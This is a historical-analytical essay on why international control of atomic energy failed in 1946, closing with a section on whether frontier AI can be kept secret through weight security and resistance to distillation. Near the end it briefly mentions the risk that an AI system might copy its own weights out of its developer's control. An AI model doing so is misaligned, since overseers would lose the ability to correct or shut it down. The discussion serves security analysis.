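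The scientists' best reply was that an attacker might escape retaliation by hiding the bombs in advance. Harold Urey, a chemist who had worked on separating uranium, reportedly said that an enemy could finish the United States as a military power by checking in trunks containing twenty bombs at the main railway stations of twenty cities. Brodie answered that the bomb was too massive and intricate for a suitcase. If agents smuggled in two or three, the police would probably find the fourth or fifth, which would warn the victim. He also thought it almost absurd to suppose that a country would not know who had attacked it. These were good answers in 1946, but he was confident about identifying the attacker partly because there were only two or three great powers to suspect.

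The Yale group saw deterrence as more than a substitute for international control. Frederick Dunn, the institute's director, wanted to use it to fix a weakness in disarmament. The more completely countries disarmed, the more one of them could gain by cheating, because a country that secretly kept or built bombs when the others had none would have a monopoly. It would gain much less if the others could still retaliate. Dunn also wanted inspection, but he did not think an agreement had to begin by removing everyone's bombs.

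### Scattering the cities

Franck's committee had raised the dispersal of cities mainly to show how drastic the alternative to an agreement would be. Its members thought dispersal would suit the Soviet Union better, because that country had immense space and a government that could order its industries to move. But they still expected Soviet leaders to dread losing Moscow and Leningrad.

The newspaper article *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea* reported Szilard's estimate to the Senate that the United States would need ten years and $20 billion a year to disperse, while the Soviet Union would need only two or three years. Each year of the American programme would have cost about as much as ten Manhattan Projects.

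The economists Jacob Marschak and Lawrence Klein and the physicist Edward Teller proposed dispersal as a serious plan in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 1946. According to JF Ptak Science Books (2010), which ridicules the scheme, it involved building 20 million houses and moving industry underground, all within ten years.

Brodie examined the shapes planners had suggested for the new cities. A city of nine square miles would lose less to a single bomb if it were a strip one mile wide and nine miles long than if it were a square. But three bombs would still destroy the strip, and the two extra bombs would cost almost nothing compared with rebuilding a city. As a strip, New York would have been as long as Pennsylvania. Brodie preferred to move only the industries the armed forces would need immediately, and to spread out hospitals, communications and other services. He wanted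 enough of the country to survive that it could hit back, which would make an attack less likely.

The government eventually tried something similar. Galison's *War against the Center* traces the idea to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, whose staff had seen Germany disperse its aircraft factories and increase production in 1944 despite heavy bombing. In 1946, after studying Hiroshima and Nagasaki, they recommended partially dispersing American centres of activity. Little happened until the Soviet test. In August 1951 Truman announced a policy of industrial dispersion that applied only to new factories.

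The hydrogen bomb then made even the drastic plans look inadequate. As Brodie had explained, the radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of a bomb's energy, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful destroys ten times the radius and a hundred times the area. The Hiroshima bomb flattened buildings out to about one and a quarter miles. In 1954 the United States tested a bomb roughly a thousand times as powerful, which would have flattened them out to about twelve miles. One of the schemes Brodie discussed divided a city into units three to five miles apart, so a single bomb of this kind could have destroyed several units.

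### War or an ultimatum

If the monopoly was going to end soon, the United States could act while it lasted. A preventive war would have destroyed Soviet power before the Soviet Union had bombs, and an ultimatum might have achieved the same security without fighting. Brodie thought the Constitution effectively ruled out striking first. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, was the best-known supporter of an ultimatum.

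Russell wanted international control of atomic energy, as the scientists did, and eventually a world government. In December 1947 he suggested that a powerful alliance invite the Soviet Union to join on the alliance's terms and threaten war if it refused. His proposal was therefore a way to impose international control rather than an alternative to it.

Philosophers still dispute what Bertrand Russell advocated. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes calling for war unconditionally from threatening war unless the Soviet Union accepts international control. He also distinguishes threats expected to succeed from threats that are not. He argues that from 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly supported a threat that he expected to succeed. In September 1945 Russell wrote privately that he "should not dream of advocating" an American war to establish a world empire. In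 1947 he thought it highly probable that the Soviet government would yield. But in May 1948 he told a correspondent, Walter Marseille, that he did not think the Russians would give way without war. Perkins finds this harsher position only in that letter.

Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, likewise argues that Russell proposed a threat to prevent war. But he also quotes an article of October 1945 in which Russell wrote that if the Soviet Union still refused after time to reflect, "A casus belli would not be difficult to find." Russell had plainly thought about carrying out the threat. He did not always distinguish between threatening war and advocating it. When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he said it was "entirely true", according to The Spectator (1996).

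Lackey (1996), in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, thinks the distinction does not excuse Russell's policy. Stalin would have yielded only if he believed the threat, and he would probably have believed it only if Truman had publicly and irrevocably committed himself to carrying it out. The policy would therefore have been either an ineffective bluff or a commitment to mass killing. Russell also had very little information about how the Soviet government would respond. Perkins is right about most of what Russell said, but Lackey's objection to the policy is still sound.

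The ultimatum also posed a military problem. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of 1946, and Soviet troops were already in the middle of Europe. A quick victory was far from assured, and a victorious alliance would still have had to police Soviet mines and factories indefinitely. Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government, proposed inviting the Soviet Union to join and going ahead without it if it refused. His proposal avoided the ultimatum, but if the Soviet Union refused, its bomb would have been outside any control and the members would have had to rely on deterrence.

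### Staying ahead

Groves wanted to use the years of monopoly to build a lead that nobody could close. Arnold Wolfers, who wrote a chapter in Brodie and colleagues' book, expected the Soviet Union to do everything it could to catch up, as any great power in its position would. He cited Molotov's promise of November 1945: "We shall have atomic energy too, and many other things." Wolfers also doubted that the monopoly was much use in negotiations. He wrote that Soviet leaders knew the United States would not drop atomic bombs to secure democracy in eastern Europe.

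The United States did try to stay ahead. It had about 170 bombs when the Soviet Union tested its first, and in 1952 it tested the first hydrogen bomb. The lead probably helped to deter a Soviet attack in the 1950s, but it did not keep American cities out of range of Soviet bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can reliably retaliate after being attacked, and on this point the scientists were right.

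### What happened after 1949

The arms race came, as the atomic scientists had predicted. In 1946 Brodie thought a great power might have 5,000 bombs after ten or fifteen years of production, and the United States passed that figure in the late 1950s. The world total peaked at about 70,000 weapons in the mid-1980s, nearly all American or Soviet, and about 12,000 remain. Any large city in the countries concerned has been vulnerable to sudden destruction for most of that time.

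Yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Fear of retaliation explains some of this but probably not all of it. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, although neither opponent could have retaliated with them. Revulsion at the weapon, fear of what allies would think and a lack of suitable targets must have mattered too. Brodie had expected that if two countries with atomic bombs went to war, the pressure to use them would quickly become unbearable. India and Pakistan fought a small war in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and used none, but Brodie had been thinking of a large war.

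The bomb also spread more slowly than many people feared. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have it in the 1970s. Nine have it today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed having it. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Germany, Japan and several other countries have the industry to build bombs but have chosen not to. Secrecy about design can explain little of this restraint, because three inexperienced physicists had designed a workable bomb from public sources by 1967.

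### Controlling materials after the knowledge was out

Part of the explanation is a form of international control much weaker than the one proposed in 1946. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It does not own mines or run enrichment plants. Governments declare their material and keep accounts of it, which the agency's inspectors check against their own measurements. The inspectors also seal containers and install cameras. They aim to detect the loss of roughly one bomb's worth of material, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material is nearly ready for use in a bomb, they aim to detect the loss within about a month. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot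 punish it, and the Council's five permanent members still have vetoes.

Most countries accept these inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the agency inspect all their nuclear material. In return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. A member can leave with three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003, three years before its first test. Franck's committee had warned of this danger in 1945.

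Export controls matter as well. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on which materials and equipment to restrict. American pressure also stopped France from selling South Korea a plant for extracting plutonium.

Libya shows why such measures can work even after the knowledge has spread. It bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, but when it gave up its programme in 2003, it was still far from producing enough fissile material for a bomb. Pakistan, however, succeeded with centrifuge designs that Khan had taken from the Netherlands, so controls could delay a determined government but not always stop it.

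Inspection has also failed. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors while it worked on enriching uranium at undeclared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency learned the scale of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Since 1997 the agency has asked countries to give inspectors wider access, but they can refuse. Controls are also only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Many governments never wanted the bomb, and others felt safe enough without it because American deterrence protected them.

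### How much was luck?

Deterrence can fail even if no government decides to attack. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for use, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban crisis, later attributed the world's survival to luck.

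The long record of peace is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 46 per cent (0.99 to the power of 77). At 5 per cent a year, it would have been about 2 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against the belief, common in 1946, that an arms race would soon end in war. But it doesn't show whether the yearly risk was very low or 1 per cent, and a risk of 1 per cent every year would make war more likely than not within a century.

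The near misses do not show that survival was only luck. Arkhipov and Petrov knew what a mistake would lead to, and that knowledge is part of how deterrence works. Some of the danger came from how governments had arranged their forces. Brodie had wanted the commander to establish that bombs were hitting the country before retaliating, and a false alarm would not have met that condition. Later governments made plans to launch on warning because they feared losing their missiles on the ground, which left them dependent on judgements like Petrov's.

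### Which premise fails

The scientists were right that other countries could build the bomb and that there was no adequate defence against it. It follows that a rival would be able to destroy American cities, but not that it would do so. To conclude that only international control could protect anyone, the scientists also needed the premise that whoever struck first would gain most, so that fear would sooner or later push one side into attacking. This premise does not hold when the victim can retaliate.

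This worry was reasonable in 1945 and remained so while most bombs sat at a few airfields that a surprise attack might destroy. It became much less plausible once both superpowers had missile submarines at sea. But the early theorists had seen the answer by 1946, using mostly the same facts as the scientists, so the scientists' mistake was in their strategy rather than their physics.

The scientists could still argue that international control was a better answer than deterrence, even if it was not the only one. Deterrence gives governments a reason not to destroy each other's cities but leaves them able to do it, deliberately or by mistake. A working system of international control would have removed more of that danger. This argument holds only if the system could have detected cheating in time and the Soviet Union would have accepted it.

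## Could agreement have been reached in 1946?

Oppenheimer wrote in *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1948) that anyone trying to understand why the talks failed would need insight into both Soviet policy and American politics. Historians still disagree about which mattered more. David Holloway emphasises Stalin's determination to have his own bomb, as do Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. Barton Bernstein and Gregg Herken put more weight on American choices. Zaidi and Dafoe, who draw on all of them, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that there were so many obstacles that removing one would probably not have produced an agreement.

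Part of the disagreement comes from mixing two questions: whether the United States made an offer the Soviet Union could reasonably have accepted, and whether Stalin would have accepted any offer an American government could make. It may be that the United States made no such offer and that Stalin would have rejected any it could have made.

### Stalin's intentions

When Baruch presented his plan, Stalin's crash programme was already ten months old. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Soviet policy after Hiroshima gave priority to building a bomb as quickly as possible and stopping the United States from gaining any diplomatic advantage from its own. Stalin did not expect an American attack soon, but he wanted to be ready for another great war, which he expected in twenty or thirty years, after Germany and Japan had recovered.

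A bomb programme does not prove that Stalin would have refused a treaty, since the United States also went on making bombs while it negotiated. Better evidence comes from the cables that he and Molotov exchanged in late 1946, which Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Beria that the Soviet "passive defense" was weak because the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov, facing American criticism on this point, suggested adding permanent control and special inspection bodies to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin agreed two days later.

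Stalin's reply was largely about tactics, although the exchange could look like the start of a compromise. In Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2030, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov*, which he signed with a cover name, he accepted that control of a ban on atomic weapons "can and should be constant". He then advised Molotov to add the American proposal on inspection to the Soviet one, so that they could present the whole as a Russian-American proposal. He did not say what inspectors would be free to see. Gromyko still rejected unlimited inspection the following May, according to the newspaper report *Soviet Refuses Full Inspection of Its Atomic Resources*, although Stalin had said in April that he was confident of a compromise.

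Craig and Radchenko think Stalin was pretending to cooperate. *The Nuclear Age*, Bischof's (2010) review of their book, quotes their phrase "semblance of cooperation" for his policy of discussing control at the United Nations, where he could use the veto to stop it. Holloway, more cautiously, writes that Stalin and Molotov paid careful attention to the negotiations, but that this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

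Gromyko was more definite. Forty years later, he said he was sure that Stalin would never have abandoned the Soviet bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up the American one. Gromyko had taken his instructions from Moscow throughout the talks, so his opinion deserves some weight. But he was recalling these events in old age, his account comes from a book his son published in 2009, and he did not report anything Stalin said.

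The Soviet evidence is generally thin. Most of the published cables come from the last three months of 1946, and they show more about what Stalin and Molotov decided to say in public than about what they would have accepted. Memoirs conflict even over simple facts. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Truman remembered Stalin replying that he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, remembered only a "thank you", and Stalin's interpreter said Stalin just nodded.

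Holloway finished *Stalin and the Bomb* before the Russian government declassified most of its records on the Soviet atomic project, though he thinks they would not have changed the fundamental story. A reviewer objected that he had assumed Stalin made every important decision himself, and so had little to say about politics among the Soviet leaders. Historians know much more about the quarrels in Washington, which may make American policy look easier to change than Soviet policy, whether or not it was.

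### Truman's intentions and Baruch's appointment

Truman officially supported international control, but he would not give up American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. He had military reasons for this. Atomic Archive notes that American conventional forces were shrinking rapidly while Soviet troops seemed to threaten eastern Europe. Some officials also expected the bomb to help them in negotiations. American diplomats tried and failed to turn it into "an absolute advantage" over the Soviet Union, according to the bookseller Powell's summary of Herken's *The Winning Weapon*.

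Few of these officials were frightened enough of an arms race to take large risks to avoid one. As late as 1948, Groves described the difference between Soviet and American industry as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946, just as the talks were beginning, the administration had given up whatever hope it had of international control.

Baruch's appointment is the critics' main example. According to American Scientist, Truman wanted someone whom conservative senators would trust, while Acheson and Lilienthal thought Baruch totally unqualified. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for their plan. His advisers included no liberals, idealists or scientists, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, and under them the plan's reservations "began to seem deliberate pitfalls". Craig and Radchenko go further and argue that nobody meant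 the Baruch Plan as a serious proposal that the Soviet Union might accept. According to a 2009 Times Higher Education review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, they think the news of Soviet spying had made it "political suicide" for Truman to trust the Soviet Union while giving up the monopoly.

Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that in 1946 the scientists spent far more energy on winning civilian control of atomic energy at home than on analysing the American plans for international control. They might otherwise have noticed the plans' weaknesses and pressed for better terms.

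All this is good evidence that the Americans never really tested what Stalin would accept, but weaker evidence that a better offer would have succeeded. A more flexible negotiator could have dropped the fight over the veto, which Acheson thought pointless. He would still have had to ask for a survey of Soviet ore and for foreign managers in Soviet atomic plants, because the Acheson–Lilienthal plan required both. Gromyko objected to this kind of interference in March 1947. If the Americans had dropped those demands too, the Senate would almost certainly have rejected the treaty.

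### Why inspection could make a country less safe

Suppose country A suspects that country B is hiding bombs at one of its ten military bases. If A's inspectors can visit two bases chosen at random, they have a one in five chance of finding the bombs, which is too low to reassure A. If they can visit all ten, they will find any bombs there but also learn how each base is defended, and A could use that knowledge to attack. If A needs to see at least seven bases to feel safe and B cannot safely open more than four, no number will satisfy both, even if both would prefer a treaty to an arms race. If B could safely open eight, they could agree on seven or eight.

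Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the trade-off between transparency and security. In their mathematical model, B decides in each period whether to arm in secret. With slightly simplified notation, B has no reason to cheat secretly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within the period.
- τ is the chance that A's monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
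- S is the value the agreement creates by sparing both countries the cost of arming or fighting. It is also the most that A can offer B as a reward for complying.
- G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it.
- k is what the attempt costs B.
- δ is a number below one that gives future gains and losses less weight than present ones.

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating. B loses it if A detects the attempt early or if B finishes the new weapons, because A then finds out about them. The right side is what B can expect to gain. Closer monitoring raises τ and so makes cheating less attractive, and A cannot rely on the agreement if monitoring is below some minimum. But A may also learn things from closer monitoring that would help it in a war. Above some maximum, A would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it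 has learned. The two countries can make a deal only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspectors learned only whether B was complying, some level of imperfect monitoring would always make an agreement possible, however much B gained by cheating. A small chance of cheating therefore does not prevent an agreement by itself. The obstacle is what else inspectors would see. According to Times Higher Education, Craig and Radchenko instead argue that agreement failed because neither government could accept even a 1 per cent chance that the other was cheating. Leaders in 1946 may indeed have been less willing to accept risks than the governments in the model.

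Zaidi and Dafoe apply Coe and Vaynman's idea to the Baruch Plan, which Coe and Vaynman do not examine themselves. Inspectors looking for secret mines and plants would have needed to travel almost anywhere in the Soviet Union. They would have learned where its atomic plants were, which would have helped the United States bomb them. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to the Soviet government to threaten its existence. The United States also had secrets to protect, including how few bombs it had and how much of the world's uranium it was trying to buy.

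Two features made the problem worse. The Soviet Union was a closed state, so foreigners moving around it would have learned a great deal unrelated to uranium. Both plans also aimed to leave countries with no bombs. As Coe and Vaynman explain, a limit of zero needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs would change the balance of power much more. The Acheson–Lilienthal board's choice to control the plants that make fissile material was at least sensible, because those plants are large and few, while a government could assemble weapons at almost any military base.

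Stalin did not think war was close, so fear of being bombed may not have been his main reason for keeping inspectors out. But a map of his plants would have stayed useful to the Americans for years, and inspectors could also have weakened his hold on the country. Coe and Vaynman's study of Iraq shows how much this second danger can matter to a dictator. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him and could have used what the inspectors saw.

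Governments have sometimes found ways around the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not safely accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors narrower access. American engineers had designed a sensor for a missile factory that could detect a banned missile leaving without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Nobody had anything comparable for an enrichment plant in 1946. The treaty also left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would have mattered much less.

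### Would an earlier approach to Moscow have helped?

Bohr had wanted the United States and Britain to approach the Soviet Union before anyone used the bomb. The Interim Committee eventually recommended telling Stalin about it, though Byrnes opposed this. At Potsdam, Truman briefly mentioned a new weapon to Stalin but did not say it was atomic. According to Holloway, the American and Soviet governments never discussed with each other what the bomb meant for them from Hiroshima until the United Nations talks opened in June 1946. Byrnes's visit to Moscow in December 1945 dealt only with setting up the commission. That they held so little diplomacy on such an important subject is the best reason to suspect that they missed an opportunity.

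Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, takes the hopeful view. He blames the confrontational mood of 1946 for the failure of Acheson's efforts and writes that if Acheson had succeeded, "the Cold War might not have been." But this claim is about the effects of success and doesn't show how likely Acheson was to succeed.

Holloway agreed with Bohr when he began his research but had changed his mind by the time he finished. He still thinks Truman should have told Stalin at Potsdam that each country knew about the other's work and that they would have to discuss it after the war. Telling him might have left less bitterness. But Stalin would still have wanted his own bomb, and he might have taken a friendly warning as a threat.

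The best time to seek agreement would have been before Hiroshima, when the Soviet project was small and Stalin had less to give up. But his spies had already told him about the American bomb, so the news would hardly have impressed him, and he would have seen what the bomb could do a few weeks later anyway. Another president may not have done better. Craig and Radchenko believe that Roosevelt intended to use the bomb to put pressure on Stalin.

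An early offer also had a disadvantage. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, cited by Zaidi and Dafoe, thinks Truman weakened his bargaining position in late 1945 by committing the United States to international control before the Soviet Union had offered anything in return. An earlier approach would probably have improved relations a little without changing the result.

### Five counterfactuals

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have been enough to produce an agreement. They list five changes that might have led to international control, all of which they consider far from what happened. The table adds the kind of evidence that would make each change more believable.

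| What would have had to be different | Evidence that would favour it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union accepts a junior position, perhaps because Stalin dies in autumn 1945 | Records of his likely successors wanting to stop the bomb programme or admit inspectors | The historian Vladislav Zubok speculates that they might have been more accommodating. Stalin thought Molotov too soft on the West, but Beria was running the bomb project |
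| The two countries have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia | Signs that either would have softened its atomic terms in return for concessions elsewhere | Disputes over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran reduced American trust. Holloway's account of the cables mentions no such bargain |
| The two countries have equal atomic and conventional forces | Later agreements that became possible because forces were more equal | The superpowers limited some missiles in the 1970s, but Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which made those missiles easy to count |
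| Leaders look much further ahead or fear an arms race far more | Leaders who changed their policy after taking a longer view | Most American policymakers looked about ten years ahead. Stalin looked further and wanted a bomb |
| The United States destroys the Soviet programme or forces the Soviet Union to stop | Proof that it could have found and destroyed the plants, or that Stalin gave way to atomic threats | The United States had few bombs and poor intelligence, and Stalin met pressure with a show of firmness |

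Stalin's death is the easiest of these to imagine, because it would have taken only one accident or illness. But it would not have removed the problem of inspection, and his successors would have had the same reasons to fear an American monopoly. Fewer conflicts in Europe would have eased the problem of inspection, since it would have been less dangerous for a friendlier country to have the information inspectors gathered. This is the most promising of the five, but it would have required Stalin to give up much of what he thought he had won in the war, or Truman to accept his keeping it.

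Greater foresight might not have helped. Zaidi and Dafoe have in mind leaders who would have foreseen the dangers of an arms race and tried to avoid it. But Stalin was thinking about a war two or three decades away, and this made the bomb more attractive to him.

The case for coercion is the weakest. According to Bischof, Molotov ignored Byrnes's attempts to use the bomb as pressure at the London conference of foreign ministers in September 1945. Even a successful attack on the Soviet programme would have meant war, and any control that followed would have been imposed on the loser rather than agreed.

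The two governments could agree when neither had to admit inspectors. On 14 December 1946 a committee of the General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on reducing armaments that included most of the wording Molotov wanted. Two weeks later the Soviet Union abstained on the report that would have turned general aims into a system of control. By then the two sides could agree on principles, but they were very unlikely to reach an agreement that either could have relied on. Stalin's decision of August 1945 had probably made such an agreement very unlikely before the talks began.

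## Can frontier AI be kept secret?

A few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. They sell access over the internet but keep the models on computers they control. Applied to AI, the "no secret" argument is that if rivals can soon match these models whatever the companies conceal, nobody can rely on the companies' lead for safety. As with the atomic bomb, "the secret" refers to several different things.

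| What might be secret | Atomic bomb, 1945 | Frontier AI | How it gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it can be done | A bomb works | A model can do a certain task | The developer announces it or sells the model |
| Principles | Nuclear physics | Published research on building and training models | Already public |
| Design | The weapon | Unpublished training methods | Theft, conversation, staff changing jobs, independent discovery |
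| Know-how | Building and running the plants | Managing very large training runs | Staff changing jobs, practice |
| Physical assets in 1945; partly digital in AI | Ore, plants and fissile material | Model weights and chips | Copying or distillation for weights; purchase, smuggling or rental for chips |

### Ideas, methods and people

Companies usually reveal what their models can do because they want to sell them. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, and hid most of the reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests, along with its weights and a paper on the method. Other laboratories had been working on similar ideas before o1 appeared, so OpenAI's announcement doesn't fully explain how quickly R1 followed. But it removed much of the doubt about whether the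 approach was worth pursuing, as the bombing of Hiroshima had done for Stalin.

The basic ideas behind frontier AI were never secret. Nearly all current language models descend from a design that Google researchers published in 2017. AI companies have since become more guarded. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training method.

RAND, an American research organisation, says that unpublished methods are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few secure servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND's researchers still think that companies can substantially reduce the risk with practical steps, and that most frontier developers may already be taking the simpler ones. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a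 hacker had entered OpenAI's internal discussion forum in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI built its models.

None of these steps stops a researcher from taking a better job. Franck's committee expected the bomb project's scientists to scatter across American universities once peace came. AI researchers move directly between competitors, and California, where many of them work, refuses to enforce most contracts that would forbid it. They take practical know-how with them as well as methods. Training a large model requires considerable know-how. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. But Meta published those figures along with much of what its engineers had learned, whereas DuPont could not publish what it had learned at Hanford.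 A capable model can also help its owner's engineers write and repair the software for the next training run, so anyone who obtains the model may now get some of the know-how too.

### Stolen weights are a working product

When a company trains a model, its computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights are stored as files, though producing them may have taken years of research and huge sums for chips and data. Like plutonium, they come from an expensive plant, but anyone with access can copy them as easily as a drawing.

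Khariton's team received Fuchs's description of the Nagasaki bomb in 1945 but still needed four years to build a bomb, mainly because the Soviet Union had to find uranium and produce plutonium. Someone who stole a model's weights and already had suitable chips and software could probably run the model within days or weeks. The company that trained the model would still have its own copy and might not notice the theft.

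The files are large but easy enough to copy and move. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could send them out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If the company limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the transfer would take more than eleven days, and the company would have a much better chance of catching the theft. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced such limits.

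A single server with eight recent AI chips has enough memory to run a model of that size for a modest number of users. Serving millions of people, or running many thousands of copies at once, takes large data centres. How much a theft matters depends on what the thief wants to do with the model. A criminal group looking for flaws in other people's software might need only one server, and could retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A government that wanted to automate much of its research or its economy would need far more chips than most thieves could get.

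Stolen weights also lose value over time. The bomb that the Soviet Union copied from a 1945 design could destroy a city just as thoroughly in 1949, but a stolen model loses commercial value once competitors release something better. Its capacity for harm falls more slowly, and only to the extent that defenders use newer models to fix the weaknesses it could exploit.

Model weights have leaked before, though the best-known cases did not involve a break-in. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. The French company Mistral lost control of a model a year later, when an employee of one of its early customers leaked it. Nobody can recall leaked weights, because every copy works as well as the original.

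### How well companies can guard them

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues examined the problem in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They identified 38 ways to attack a developer, which include bribing staff as well as breaking into computers, and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should resist:

- **Level 1:** amateurs.
- **Level 2:** professional hackers looking for easy targets.
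- **Level 3:** criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders.
- **Level 4:** ordinary operations by leading state agencies.
- **Level 5:** the same agencies when the theft is a top priority for them.

They advised companies to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, and strengthen the software through which staff use the models. They thought developers could not yet reach level 5 and would probably need help from national security agencies. Researchers have since begun to write a standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which aims only for a system that "could plausibly thwart" the most determined state attacks.

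Companies do not publish their levels. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with perhaps some level 4 work at the most advanced. That guess may be out of date, but if it is roughly right, a state that badly wanted a particular model could probably have stolen it.

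Frontier AI is hard to keep secret partly because the companies are reluctant to slow down. The newsletter *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes security teams that want more protection but are trying not to delay development. Groves faced the same conflict, and even his wartime powers did not keep spies out of Los Alamos. The newsletter also lists a danger Groves did not face, that an AI system might copy its own weights out of the company's control.

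These measures can still be worth taking even if they eventually fail. A company that moves from level 2 to level 4 shuts out most criminals and many governments, even if the strongest intelligence agencies can still get in. It may also force those agencies to spend more time and take more risks to steal each model. Models become outdated, so a delay of several months can make a theft much less valuable.

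### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can learn from a model without stealing anything from a server. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The technique is common and legitimate when the owner permits it, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competitors.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), describes millions of requests since late 2024 that yielded billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). To get around bans on customers in China, the companies allegedly bought access through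 resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

The agencies wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and made their development "significantly shorter", but did not estimate how many months it saved. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek had already released R1 in January, so those two models could have helped only with later versions. The agencies also count gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI lets anyone download its weights.

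Anthropic had published its own figures in February 2026, attributing about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more likely. Answers from a stronger model are excellent training material, but a company still needs chips, a good model of its own to start from, and engineers who know what to ask. The American agencies have shown that the copying was widespread, but not that it was the main reason the gap narrowed.

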